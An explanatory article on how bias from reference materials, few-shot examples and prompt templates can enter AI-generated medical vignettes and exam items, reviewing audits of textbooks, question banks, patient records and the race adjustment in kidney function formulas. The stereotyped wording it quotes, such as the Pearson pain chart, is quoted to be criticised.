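# Bias from reference materials and prompt templates in AI-generated medical teaching content, and how human review can catch it

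## How does a language model write medical teaching material, and where can bias enter?

Medical schools teach and test clinical reasoning with short written patient cases called *vignettes*. A vignette gives a patient's age, sex, complaint, history and test results, and the student works out what is wrong or what to do next. An *item* is an exam question together with its answer options or model answer, and clinical items usually open with a vignette. Good items take a long time to write. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many teachers and examiners have used large language models to write first drafts. These models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, produce text in response to a written request.

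Medical educators now commonly use language models to write teaching material. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Generative AI in Academic Medicine* (2025) summarizes two of its surveys of schools in the United States and Canada, and lists exam authoring and clinical simulation among the educational uses. Of those schools, 56% offered guidance on how to word requests to a model. NBME, which co-sponsors the US medical licensing examination, has tried model-written "starter drafts" of exam items. According to its *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* (2026), committees of physicians and other health professionals then author and vet each item themselves. *AI-supported case-based learning in medical education* (Abidi, Almazan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies in which models also wrote cases for class discussion, marked students' work and played simulated patients, meaning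 patient roles for training that a model acts out from a written script.

Bias here means that the material portrays or treats patients differently by race, sex, age, disability or another group label without a medical reason. It can enter at several stages of the writing, and telling these stages apart requires some understanding of how a language model writes.

### From a prompt to a patient case

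A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, its developer has it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. To write new text, the software gives the model the text so far, receives a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Suppose the text so far is "A 58-year-old", and the model gives "man" a 70% probability of coming next and "woman" 30% (these numbers are invented). If the software picks at random according to those probabilities, about seventy of a hundred cases will describe men. If it always picks the most likely token, all hundred will. Nobody asked for either result, and no single case would look odd to a reader.

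The text that the user sends to the model is the *prompt*. People who need many items rarely write each prompt by hand and instead use a *prompt template*, a reusable instruction with slots. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives a one-line example for sorting social media posts, "Classify the tweet as positive or negative", followed by a slot. The software inserts each tweet into its own copy of the line and sends the result to the model. A medical equivalent might read "Write a vignette about a {age}-year-old {sex} with {disease}". Any slanted phrase in the template's fixed words is repeated in every prompt. This template also has no slot for race, occupation or home life, so if a vignette mentions any of these, that detail came from the model.

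Exam conventions determine some of the details a question must include. *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for the Korean Medical Licensing Examination, where a vignette must start with age and sex, then give the complaint, history, examination and laboratory results in that order. Its worked example is a 5-year-old boy with five days of fever and red eyes. The correct next step is intravenous immunoglobulin, because the signs fit Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels in children. The answer would be the same for a girl, but the format requires the model to choose a sex, and over a few hundred items those choices form a picture of who gets which disease.

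Users can steer a model with examples as well as instructions. A *few-shot example* is a sample of the desired output that the user places in the prompt for the model to imitate. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) uses country-and-capital prompts such as "Germany: Berlin, Greece: Athens, Japan:". The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the model has to infer the task from the pairs. But Berlin and Athens are also the largest cities in their countries, so the pairs fit the task of naming the largest city equally well, and whoever wrote them may never have noticed.

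The same is true of sample vignettes, which contain far more to copy. If three sample cases of alcoholic liver disease all feature unemployed men, the prompt contains as much evidence that the patient should be an unemployed man as it does that the question should have five answer options. Kim and colleagues recommend three to five good examples per prompt, since models without any tend to drift from the required format. They note that well-made examples lead models to reproduce the tone, length and reasoning patterns of established exams. It is hard to see how to get that benefit without the risk that the model also copies the patients' demographics.

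Some users split the job into steps, which Kim and colleagues call multi-stage prompting: first the topic, then the vignette, the question, the options, a hidden explanation and self-criticism. This reduces logical errors, but every later stage builds on the patient described in the vignette.

*Reference material is* any text that the model receives as a basis for what it writes, such as a patient record, a textbook passage, a guideline or an old exam question. The user can paste it in, or software can search a collection and add the relevant documents to the prompt, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Kim and colleagues favour this method partly as a remedy for one kind of bias. They report that ChatGPT sometimes brought North American treatment protocols that did not suit Peru into its answers on the country's licensing examination. Limiting the collection to national guidelines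 and approved drugs brings the model's output closer to local practice, but it would also bring the output closer to whatever else those documents contain, including any bias.

Old exam items can serve as reference material too. In 2024 and 2025 the American Board of Family Medicine had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 25 "clone items" from validated sources. A clone tests the same point as its original with different surface features. In *Lessons Learned in Evaluating Generative Artifical Intelligence (AI) for Clone Item Development*, Wang, Price and colleagues (2026) found 23 of the 25 usable, but only after extensive editing, and judged 18 of the question texts clinically implausible as first written. The patient is an obvious surface feature to vary, so the model may be free to decide whom the question is about even though the original item controls what it tests.

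### One pipeline from start to finish

In October 2024, researchers working with Chinese hospitals described a pipeline with nearly all of these parts. It was designed to produce questions and answers on chronic disease in older people, in the style of a medical qualification exam.

The exam questions drew on a database of patients from selected hospitals in southern, northern and central China. All were at least 65 and had at least one of five conditions: coronary heart disease, high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and osteoporosis. The researchers excluded people who had late-stage cancer and less than three months to live, were completely disabled and unable to communicate, or could not cooperate with follow-up. These exclusions are sensible for a cohort study, and the age limit fits an exam about older patients. But the exclusions also mean that no question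 could be based on the record of a patient who cannot communicate, and doctors who treat older people will meet many such patients.

The researchers first used language models to condense raw patient records into admission reports and summaries, following semi-structured templates that drew on expert knowledge. The records held demographic and socioeconomic details, medications, test results and scores for things like frailty, nutrition and cognition. The exam-writing models received the condensed versions, not the raw records. The reference material was therefore partly machine-written, and software had selected which facts about a patient to keep before anyone asked for a question.

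Medical experts then sampled cases from the database and wrote four open-ended questions with answers to serve as few-shot examples. The researchers drew 30 admission reports at random, used templates to join the sample questions to each report, and sent the prompts to eight models, which generated 240 questions. With guidance from medical experts, they processed this set for diversity and professionalism and sampled 30 questions from it. All eight models then answered these 30 questions, with the sample question-and-answer pairs in the prompt, which gave 240 answers. The models, which included Meta's Llama 3 and Tencent's Hunyuan, dated from 2024 and were mostly closed commercial products. They are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the structure of the process is much less dated.

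The researchers counted how many words in each output did not appear in the input, a measurement that bears directly on where bias might come from. The share was 7.4% for questions and 68.8% for answers. Leaving aside function words such as "of", a question averaged about 41 words and an answer about 139, so a typical question had roughly three words that were not in the input and a typical answer had about 95.

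A generated question is therefore mostly a rearrangement of the record and the examples, so a slant in it probably started there, while a generated answer comes mostly from what the model learned in training. The style of the outputs fits this reading. The questions closely resembled the experts' samples, but the answers were long and discursive even though the sample answers were very short, which the researchers attributed to training. Llama 3, whose training text was mainly English, occasionally answered a Chinese question in English.

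Word counts are limited evidence because they measure only overlap in vocabulary. A new word may be just a synonym, and a question that takes every word from the record can still distort it by leaving things out. In the project, Hunyuan omitted clinical information in this way when it wrote a question about treatment whose details did not support any diagnosis. A question about which tests to order next would have been sensible. A model that leaves out a test result can just as easily leave out that a patient lives with family while keeping the detail that he drinks.

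In another feedback step, experts wrote 20 short reviews of generated answers, giving correct answers, incorrect answers and the reasons for the errors. The researchers included these reviews in new prompts, and the models used them to produce 43 revised answers without any retraining. The reviews served as few-shot examples of how to fix an answer, and they could influence revisions of answers that the reviewing expert had never read.

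### A warning that nobody tested

The researchers warned that biases in the reference materials and prompt templates could affect the models and might lead to discriminatory output. They called for people to check any generated content meant for medical education, and to correct or reject it where needed, before it is used.

The warning is a reasonable prediction given how the pipeline works, but the project did not test it. Medical experts scored the outputs from 1 to 5. They judged questions on coherence, sufficiency of key information, correctness and professionalism, and answers on coherence, factual consistency, support from evidence and professionalism. None of these scores compares one group of patients with another.

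Professionalism comes closest, since its definition included adherence to the ethical standards of the profession. But the same score also covered accurate terminology, relevant and consistent medical content, and depth. A 3 out of 5 could reflect a demeaning description of a patient or a loosely used technical term, and a reader couldn't tell which from the score. Scoring one text at a time would also miss patterns that appear only across many texts, like the seventy men in a hundred.

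The researchers could have run two other checks. One is a *counterfactual test*, which changes only the patient's group label, for instance from man to woman, to see whether the output changes. They considered doing this with additional AI models but decided against it because they thought the results might be ambiguous or foregone. The other is to compare how the models and physicians portray patients. The researchers had a separate group of human experts write questions and answers from the same cases and prompts, but used these texts only to compare quality scores.

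Other work on generated items has much the same gap. Wang and colleagues had reviewers assess clinical accuracy, the plausibility of wrong options, the quality of explanations and the references. Kim and colleagues provide a nine-item checklist for authors that covers things like the order of the vignette and the length of the options, but not how the item portrays its patient. They do ask examiners to look for *differential item functioning*, a statistical sign that equally able candidates from different groups have different chances of getting an item right. That check protects the people who sit the exam, but it would not flag an item that teaches every group the same stereotype if all groups answer it equally well.

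### The points of entry

Bias can enter a finished item at five points, and each calls for its own kind of test.

- Training data fills whatever the prompt leaves open. This happens even when a model has a script to follow: in an Australian study that Abidi and colleagues summarise, ChatGPT went beyond its case script in 79 of 547 responses. Experts found the additions medically correct, but they came from outside the script. To isolate this source, an experimenter can ask for cases with no documents and no examples and count who turns up.
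- Reference material supplies the facts and much of the wording. It can be wrong about a group, or silent about one. The test is to swap the document and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
- Few-shot examples pass on their accidental regularities along with the intended ones. With only four examples, as in the Chinese project, one unusual patient makes up a quarter of the pattern. Here the experimenter would change who the sample patients are.
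- The template determines which features of a patient the user specifies and which the model picks, and its fixed wording recurs in every item. Rewording it, or adding a slot, shows how much it matters.
- The reviewer may miss a problem or add one. Victoria Yaneva, who directs data science at NBME, makes the point that people as well as AI can introduce bias. Where reviewers' corrections go back into prompts, a reviewer's blind spot can spread to items that the reviewer never saw. Comparing drafts from before and after review would expose it.

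In practice these sources overlap. All eight models in the Chinese project worked from the same 30 reports and the same four sample questions. If only one model's questions had shown a slant, its training would be the likely cause. A slant common to all eight could come from the shared reports, examples and templates, or from the large body of text that different developers all use for training. To tell which, researchers would need an experiment that changed one of these at a time.

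## When is a patient's race, sex or sexuality in teaching material discriminatory?

A vignette can mention that a patient is Black, female or gay for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason, so a reviewer can't identify discriminatory cases just by searching for those words. Reviewers need to know which faults to look for, including some that appear only when several cases are compared.

### Four kinds of fault

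Demeaning or stigmatising wording is the easiest fault to point to. An invented example is "A 24-year-old man with sickle cell disease is back again, claiming 10/10 pain." *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* defines such language as wording that carries negative connotations, labels or blames patients, or judges them for their identity, illness or experiences. Some of it is crude, like "junkie", but "claiming" is subtler because it casts doubt on the patient without giving a reason. *Beyond Words*, which proposes exercises on the ethics of medical notes, contrasts the phrases "with 10/10 pain" and "stating he has 10/10 pain" in describing a patient's arrival.

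A false claim about a group can be worded politely, as in "She has only ever had female partners, so she does not need cervical screening." Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) used this misconception to test models in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*. Human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, can pass between women, and the usual screening guidelines apply. Many false claims about racial groups belong to *race-based medicine*, meaning clinical rules or claims that treat race as a biological category. A reviewer can at least check claims like these against the evidence.

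Stereotyped links between a group and a disease or behaviour are harder to judge. "A 29-year-old gay man has a fever and a rash, and the diagnosis is HIV" is a realistic case, but it becomes a problem if gay men appear in the course only with sexually transmitted infections and never with unrelated conditions such as gallstones. Similarly, if every heavy drinker in the cases is a man, students may not think to ask women about alcohol. *Gender bias in the clinical reasoning steps of medical students*, from the University of Lausanne, identified drinking and occupational history as subjects that students need to explore more systematically with female patients.

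The remaining fault is omission, as when all forty rashes in a skin course are pink or red, as they look on pale skin, even though each case could be accurate on its own. Lee, Gilliland and colleagues (2022), in *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes*, warn that leaving out race, sexual orientation and social circumstances may teach "cultural blindness", but also that mentioning them without context may reinforce bias. People who agree that a set of cases is unfair may therefore still disagree about how to fix it.

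### Three standards and ten patients

Under one standard, the patients in a set of cases should resemble the people who have the disease. *Misrepresentation* measures the gap in percentage points, as a group's share of the cases minus its share of real patients with the disease. Under another standard, groups should be represented equally or, in a softer version, in a mix like that of the general population. Under the third, a case may mention identity only where it is clinically relevant.

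A hypothetical medical school in a city with equal numbers of Black and white residents uses ten cases to teach lupus, an autoimmune disease that can affect the joints, skin and kidneys. Eight of the patients are Black women, one is a white woman and one is a Black man, and every case gives the patient's race in its first line. In nine cases, students have to make a diagnosis, which they can do from the symptoms and blood tests alone. In the tenth, they have to explain why Black women in the city wait longer to see a specialist.

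This set of cases closely matches disease rates. *Effect of race and sex on lupus diagnosis in primary care* (Howren, Tran and colleagues, 2026) cites Californian rates of new lupus diagnoses per 100,000 people per year: 30.5 for Black women, 5.3 for white women, 2.1 for Black men and 0.6 for white men. At these rates, new patients in the invented city would be 79% Black women, 14% white women, 5% Black men and 2% white men. Black women are 80% of the cases, one percentage point more than the rates predict.

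The set fails badly on equal representation because it has eight patients from one group and no white men. Only the tenth case passes a test of relevance. The other nine need editing because the patient's race doesn't affect the answer.

Changing the set to meet one standard can make it fail another. If the author changes it to three Black women, three white women, two Black men and two white men, Black women fall to 30% of the cases, 49 points below their share of real patients. If the author instead deletes race from the nine cases, nobody can check the racial balance. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Andrew and Montalbano (2025) got ChatGPT to write more varied cases of inherited diseases, but this made the proportions less realistic for most of the diseases. *Using artificial intelligence to create diverse and inclusive medical case vignettes* also reports that maximizing diversity made the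 cases somewhat less representative.

Educators have made opposite choices about when to state a patient's race. The UK house style for exam questions gives only the patient's age, sex and relevant details. Jawaid (2025), in *Race and Ethnicity in UK Medical Licensing Assessment Single Best Answer Questions*, recommends stating race or ethnicity only where relevant, and then among the clinical observations, because a label in the first line may lead a student to settle on a diagnosis too early. *Curating a Case Catalog* describes a collection of teaching cases in the US state of Georgia whose editors aimed for patients at least as diverse as the state's population. They worried that readers would assume a patient's race if the case didn't state it. Between 2016 and 2020 they raised the share of cases that state the patient's race from 10.2% to 95.5%. They also moved race out of the opening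 line, as Jawaid recommends, but put it in the social history, where the patient reports it.

Shepherd, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Time to normalise protected characteristics in written assessments*, object to the relevance standard. If patients are gay only when that explains their illness, they argue, the policy marks minorities as deviant. This is a serious problem, because a rule meant to prevent stereotyped links between identity and illness can create them across a whole course. Some cases also fall between relevant and irrelevant, and Chang and colleagues allow for a middle category in which identity could matter to care but need not. For example, a standard estimate of kidney function shouldn't depend on whether a man is trans unless he takes testosterone, and even then the evidence is unclear.

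Part of the conflict disappears if a school applies some standards to each set of cases and others to the whole catalogue. A lupus set can be mostly women while the catalogue has a balanced mix of patients, including many Black women with appendicitis or a broken wrist. The remaining dispute is whether the lupus cases should include a patient's race as a clue.

### Are teaching cases supposed to be stereotypes?

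Many teachers would answer that teaching cases are meant to show typical patients. Beginners learn a disease as an *illness script*, a mental sketch of who gets it, how it starts and what it looks like, and they add the exceptions later. In *The Use of Race, Ethnicity, and Region Associations*, Erickson, Cerjanic and colleagues (2023) accept that mental shortcuts help students learn and apply a large volume of information, but object to demographic ones. According to *Swayed by Stereotypes* (2016), an article in Synapse, the student newspaper of the University of California, San Francisco, students hear that they should both guard against stereotypes and use them to narrow down the possible diagnoses.

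Demographic clues can be very informative at the start of an investigation, but they matter much less once there is good evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a disease after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. In the Californian figures, the rate of lupus is about 51 times as high in Black women as in white men. Suppose a Black woman and a white man have the same joint pain and fatigue, and these symptoms bring her chance of lupus to 50%. His chance is then about 2%. If both then have a test result that is a hundred times more common with lupus than without it, her chance rises to 99% and his to 66%. The strengths of the symptoms and the test are invented, and the calculation assumes that they mean the same in both patients, but the pattern is general.

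This argument only justifies clues that are as strong in teaching material as they are in life. If all ten lupus patients are Black women, the student learns a rate of 100% instead of 79% and never sees a lupus patient who isn't a Black woman.

Howren and colleagues tested how a patient's race and sex affect practising doctors' diagnoses. They sent 1,031 US primary care physicians a lupus case that was identical except for the patient's race and sex, and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. Of the doctors who read about a Black woman, 72.2% listed lupus, compared with 68.0% for a white woman, 60.1% for a Black man and 55.3% for a white man. A doctor who leaves lupus off a list of three may never test for it, even if, as defenders of prototypes can fairly argue, the doctors were following the real rates of the disease. Doctors also listed unrelated conditions, such as sexually transmitted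 infections, for 15.8% of the Black men and 5.1% of the white women, despite identical symptoms. After doctors saw laboratory results typical of lupus, the gap between Black women and white men was still about ten points, though the overall difference between the four versions then fell just short of statistical significance.

A second problem is that race often stands in for a patient's circumstances. Jawaid argues that health differences between ethnic groups arise mainly from social conditions and racism, and only secondarily from biology. A student can't tell from the word "Black" in a vignette whether the patient has poor housing or waited a long time for a specialist, but the case could state those facts. USMLE (2019), the programme behind the US medical licensing examination, treats race as a social construct with no link to biology or susceptibility to disease. According to ECFMG's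 *USMLE Review Focuses on Patient Individuality*, it does accept that ancestry, if known, may matter biologically.

*Racial Identity and Relevance in Teaching Clinical Skills and Diagnostic Medicine* notes that some educators, including physicians of colour, support the use of racial categories when the aim is to bring out social and structural causes. Clinical guidelines can also make race relevant to a question. Mohan, Pishia and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of ethnicity information in single best answer questions*, point out that UK and international guidelines recommend a different first drug for Black patients with high blood pressure. However examiners word a question about that choice, they must either leave race out and make the question ambiguous or include it and teach a race-based rule.

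Students also need practice with patients who differ from the typical case. Men with lupus are more likely than women to have severe disease at diagnosis and tend to do worse, so a missed diagnosis can do them serious harm. Doctors who correctly suspected lupus took a median of 175 seconds when the patient was a white man, against 133 to 154 seconds for the other versions. A typical patient is a good choice for the first lupus case a student reads, but being typical is a weak reason to use the same kind of patient in the tenth.

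### Does biased material change what learners do?

The best-known evidence comes from *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016). The researchers recruited 418 medical students and residents and analysed responses from the 222 who were white, American and native speakers of English. Each participant read two mock cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one about a Black patient and the other about a white patient, then rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a medication. The researchers counted recommending a narcotic as accurate because most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted would have prescribed one in each case. Participants then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false.

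Half of them rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. Of the second-year students, 42% thought it at least possible that Black people have thicker skin. Participants who endorsed false beliefs one standard deviation more than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations were accurate 15 percentage points less often for the Black patient. Participants one standard deviation below average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and the accuracy of their recommendations did not differ significantly between the two patients.

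Hoffman and colleagues measured these beliefs but did not teach them, so the study can't show that the beliefs caused the worse treatment or that teaching caused the beliefs. First-year students endorsed 15% of the false statements on average, third-years 5% and residents 7%. These are different people at different stages, but the pattern doesn't suggest that medical training was instilling the beliefs. The treatment result is also somewhat fragile, because it just misses the usual threshold for significance in two standard models for yes-or-no outcomes (p = 0.061 and 0.054). The study does give a good reason to keep claims about thick skin out of teaching cases, but it doesn't show how many such cases it would take to make a student believe one.

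In 2018, Goddu and colleagues tested the effect of demeaning wording by randomly assigning medical students and residents to read a neutral or a biased description of a patient with sickle cell disease. According to the summary in *Words Matter*, those who read the biased version were more likely to view the patient negatively and less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. The wording of a vignette can therefore change a treatment decision, at least right after reading. Students can also learn to spot such wording. In *When Words Shape Care*, first-year students got better at recognising "claims" as biased language after a one-hour workshop.

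Experiments that add a group label to exam questions have had more mixed results. Mohan and colleagues gave 267 final-year students in London a 200-question practice exam in two versions, each of which stated the patient's ethnicity in about half the questions. They assigned ethnicities at random in line with London's census, and physicians checked that the correct answers stayed the same. Students scored 79.8% on questions with ethnicity and 80.3% on questions without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

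Scores on some individual questions changed more. When a man with breathlessness, bloody sputum and fluid around the lung was described as "Indian", the share of correct answers fell by 9.8 percentage points, perhaps because students thought of tuberculosis. When a question on high blood pressure stated the patient's ethnicity, the share rose by 11 points. Both effects are plausible, but with roughly 130 students per version and 195 questions in the analysis, chance alone would produce several gaps of about that size. Chance would also make two identical versions of a typical question differ by about as much as the median gap of 3.1 points, which Mohan and colleagues report as significant.

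A US trial used questions in which details about the patient might lead students to rely on a stereotype. According to The Pathologist's *Bias Study Raises Concerns Over Medical Education* (2026), 376 students and first-year residents answered questions with or without details such as race, gender identity or sexual orientation. These details did most harm where they could distract from the clinical picture. Differences also appeared in questions on sarcoidosis in Black patients and on testing gay patients for sexually transmitted infections. Cullen Lilley, who led the study, explained in the College of American Pathologists' *Red Flags in the Lab* (2026) that such details led students away from a common disease and towards a wrong answer. Recruitment fell short of the target, and the news report gives no effect sizes, but the result is compatible with the London one. A randomly chosen ethnicity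 is usually irrelevant to the question, so an average over 195 questions can hide harm in the few where a stereotype makes a wrong answer tempting.

Shepherd and colleagues randomly assigned 200 students to groups that answered 15 questions with different kinds of patient description, and found no overall difference between the groups. Students who saw a mixture of descriptions did worse on the questions that mentioned ethnicity or an LGBT+ identity. But the groups in which every question mentioned one of these did no worse than the control group, so the students who saw a mixture may have done worse because those particular questions were harder. *Unconscious bias in students of health professions* also found no consistent bias by gender, migration background or sexual orientation when students rated how well they expected to get on with patients in vignettes.

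These experiments record how learners respond to a text, given the associations they already have. They don't show what a year of slanted cases would add. No published study appears to have taught students with biased AI-generated material and then followed how they treated patients. Studies of teaching with generated cases have measured other outcomes. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, Banerjee, Haddad and colleagues (2026) followed 81 first-year students in Dubai who worked with AI-generated, faculty-checked cases. The students liked the cases and got better grades than the previous year's class, but neither result would reveal a stereotype they had picked up from the cases.

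## What biases do medical textbooks, question banks and patient records already contain?

A language model given a textbook chapter, old exam questions or a patient's notes also receives any faults their writers left in them. Researchers have audited all three kinds of source, mostly in the United States, and found demeaning wording, dubious claims about groups, stereotyped associations and omissions. Their counts vary enormously, often because they counted different things.

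### Question banks

Old exam questions are the obvious few-shot examples for generating new ones. Over 90% of US medical students prepare for at least one licensing exam with practice questions from the company UWorld. *Race, Ethnicity, and Immigration Status in a Medical Licensing Educational Resource* (Cerdeña, Jaswaney and Plaisime, 2021) examined all 3,537 questions in UWorld's bank for Step 2, the clinical knowledge exam, as it stood in summer 2020.

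Only 123 questions (3.5%) mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or immigration status, in the question or the explanation of the answer. In 55 of these, this detail was a clue to the right answer, and in 15 it pointed towards a wrong one. In another 22 it had no apparent purpose, and 16 of those 22 patients were white. Whiteness tended to appear as description and other identities as a hint. Only one question put a patient's identity in a social context, by mentioning that an immigrant had few social supports.

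In one question with a misleading label, a Black patient has a cough and breathlessness. His doctors give him steroids for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and he gets worse because he actually has histoplasmosis, a fungal infection. The question is a decent warning against diagnosing by race, but its explanation also calls sarcoidosis a reasonable guess given his symptoms and race, so students get the association between race and sarcoidosis along with the warning.

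Because so few questions in such a bank mention race, ethnicity or origin, a teacher who picks five at random as examples has an 84% chance of getting none that do. The model then has to rely on its training for these details. If the teacher instead picks five that do mention them, to get more diverse patients, the label will be a diagnostic clue in about two of the five. The model could easily copy that pattern too.

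Ripp and Braun's 2017 audit of a question bank for Step 1, the earlier licensing exam, found that a much higher share of questions, 20.6%, mentioned race or ethnicity. According to Mohan and colleagues' summary of the audit, non-white patients were under-represented and appeared with a narrower range of diseases. Cerdeña and colleagues think the fall from 20.6% to 3.5% may have happened because writers deliberately removed mentions of race, but they also point out that the two exams differ. They don't want race removed altogether, because they expect readers to picture an unlabelled patient as white.

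The USMLE has changed since many practice questions came out. In 2019 the USMLE program began reviewing all its questions for stereotypes, which it expected to take three to four years, and started describing race as reported by the patient. It also asks candidates after each exam whether any portrayal promoted a stereotype. These steps are evidence of effort. Counting stereotypes in the live questions before and after the review would provide better evidence, but exam owners keep those questions secret.

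Examiners outside the United States seem to rarely mention a patient's ethnicity. Mohan and colleagues cite an audit by Marjadi of 3,566 exam questions from one Australian and two European medical schools. Of the questions about a patient, 94% gave the patient's sex, 89% gave age, 7.2% gave ethnicity and 1.1% gave sexual orientation.

Exam questions also reach models without a teacher pasting them in. *DiversityMedQA* (Rawat, Moon and colleagues, 2024) builds its bias test from MedQA, a collection of over 12,000 board exam questions that researchers use to measure models' medical ability.

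### Textbooks and lectures

Textbooks have more room than exam questions for explicit claims about groups. *Race in the Reading* (2022) examines the second edition of the American Academy of Pediatrics' textbook of paediatric care and identifies problems including overgeneralised claims, claims based on limited data, racial stereotypes and contradictory statements about race. Contradictions can be a problem for retrieval-augmented generation because the model may receive only one of the conflicting statements.

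Lectures are harder to audit but draw similar complaints. Andrew and Montalbano cite reports from students that lecturers use race and ethnicity imprecisely and inconsistently, and explain differences between groups inadequately. *Misrepresenting Race*, a 2021 article by Amutah and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine, is about medical schools' role in spreading physician bias. If a teacher gives a model lecture slides as reference material, the slides may show a rate of disease by race without explaining it, since any explanation may have been spoken aloud.

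The best-documented omission is dark skin in images. Louie and Wilkes drew attention to it in medical textbooks in 2018, and newer audits suggest that it persists:

- Nagata, Ohde and Kottner (2026), in *Representation of different skin colors in German nursing textbooks*, sorted 475 images from ten books on a ten-step scale of skin tone. About 93% fell in the four lightest steps and none in the three darkest.
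- *Skin Tone Representation of Early Lyme Disease in Medical Education Resources* covers 16 resources with 47 images, of which three show dark skin. Websites did somewhat better than textbooks.
- *Analysis of the representation of skin tone diversity amongst medical resources* covers rheumatic diseases. The average skin tone in textbook images was 2.3 on the same ten-step scale, with no significant change between 2009 and 2022.

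These audits counted pictures, but a model that writes vignettes works mostly from text. The pictures and the text are probably related, since an author who captions a photograph of pale skin will naturally write "red" or "pink". But image counts don't measure how common such descriptions are in the text.

### The Pearson page on pain

In October 2017 the educational publisher Pearson apologised for page 161 of its 2014 textbook *Nursing: A Concept-Based Approach to Learning*. A section on that page, "Cultural Differences in Response to Pain", listed how patients from various ethnic and religious groups commonly behave. According to the excerpt reprinted in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (Harper's, 2018), Chinese patients might not ask for medication because they did not want to take the nurse away from something more important. Filipino patients might refuse it because they saw pain as the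 will of God, and Hindus believed they had to endure pain to prepare for a better next life.

Mic's *Pearson issues apology for publishing racist theories about treating pain* reports that a Facebook user, Onyx Moore, posted the page on a Monday and that Pearson apologised that Thursday. Moore's objection was practical as well as moral. Pain News Network's *Nursing Textbook Slammed for Racist Content on Pain* quotes Moore arguing that the claims had no evidence behind them and encouraged nurses to ignore what patients told them. A nurse who believes that Chinese patients don't ask for pain relief might offer it unprompted, which would be harmless, but one who believes that Filipino patients don't want it might not offer it at all.

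Pearson maintained that cultural attitudes to pain were an important topic and that it had presented them badly. That is a fair defence of the topic, but it doesn't explain how the chart passed editorial review, which a University of Alabama post on the affair noted Pearson was looking into. Several entries were hedged with "may", and the chart was evidently meant to help nurses care for people from other cultures. An editor scanning for hostile language could have missed the problem for both reasons, and so could someone reviewing a model's output.

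The correction was also limited. Pearson's statement, in Books+Publishing's *Pearson apologises for ‘inappropriate’ textbook content*, covered only the passage, which the company removed from current electronic editions and future print ones. IBTimes UK's *Racist nursing book* had reported instead that Pearson withdrew the whole book. Copies already on shelves still contain page 161, so a school that scans its library to build a collection for a model could include it. The wording also survives in news coverage, alongside criticism of it.

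A generator of simulated patients could use a page like this almost as a ready-made script, because the page gives the group, behaviour and motive needed to write instructions for a patient role.

### Patient records

Patient records can contain bias even though they describe individuals, because doctors and nurses write them. Auditors have found that the wording varies with the patient's race. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 hospital admission notes. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* reports wording that casts doubt on the patient's history in 71.0% of 54,936 admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites another large study that found stigmatising language in 42.8%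 to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note.

Much of this spread probably comes from differing definitions. A search limited to openly insulting words will catch few notes. Adding verbs like "claims", or quotation marks, which *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* describes as a possible sign of disbelief, will catch far more, including some where the doctor had a good reason to record uncertainty. The totals differ, but in both studies of admission notes, the wording in question was more common in notes about Black patients.

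How much a case writer should worry about biased wording in patient records depends on how it is defined. The Chinese exam project drew 30 admission reports at random. In a draw of 30 notes from records like those in the US studies, about 21 would contain language of doubt by the broad measure. By the narrow measure, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one of the 30 contained stigmatising language. Removing names and dates, as privacy rules require, would leave this wording in place.

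### The race adjustment in kidney formulas

The Pearson page was already objectionable when it was printed. The race adjustment in kidney function formulas is a harder case because guidelines recommended it for about two decades, and a textbook that omitted it would have departed from the guidelines.

Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, so a high level in the blood suggests that the kidneys are working poorly. Laboratories estimate the kidneys' filtration rate from the creatinine level and the patient's age and sex, using a formula that gives a result in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. A normal result for younger adults is above 90, according to OPTN (2022), the network that runs the US transplant waiting list. A result below 60 for more than three months indicates moderate to severe chronic kidney disease.

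*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the race adjustment in kidney function estimates to a 1999 formula based on 1,628 patients. The formula's developers saw that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants of the same age, sex and measured kidney function. They therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by a fixed number, which was 1.21 in the final version. Study staff had assigned race by skin colour, and the analysis counted Hispanic and Asian participants as white. The developers cited greater muscle mass in Black people, but the studies they relied on used convenience samples and had no validated way of measuring muscle. A replacement formula in 2009, based on a much larger pool of people, lowered the multiplier to 1.159.

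NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference* preserves the 2009 formula, which multiplies a creatinine term by 0.993 for each year of age and by 1.018 for women, and ends with "× 1.159 [if African American]". For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 308 micromoles per litre, the result is 18.0 without the last step. If his record says he is Black, it becomes 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9.

That difference could affect when he got a new kidney. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start to earn priority on the US waiting list once their result falls below 20, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. A white man with the same blood test would already qualify, but the Black man would have to wait until his unadjusted result fell to about 17.3. If he lost two points a year, he would qualify about 16 months later than a white man with identical kidneys.

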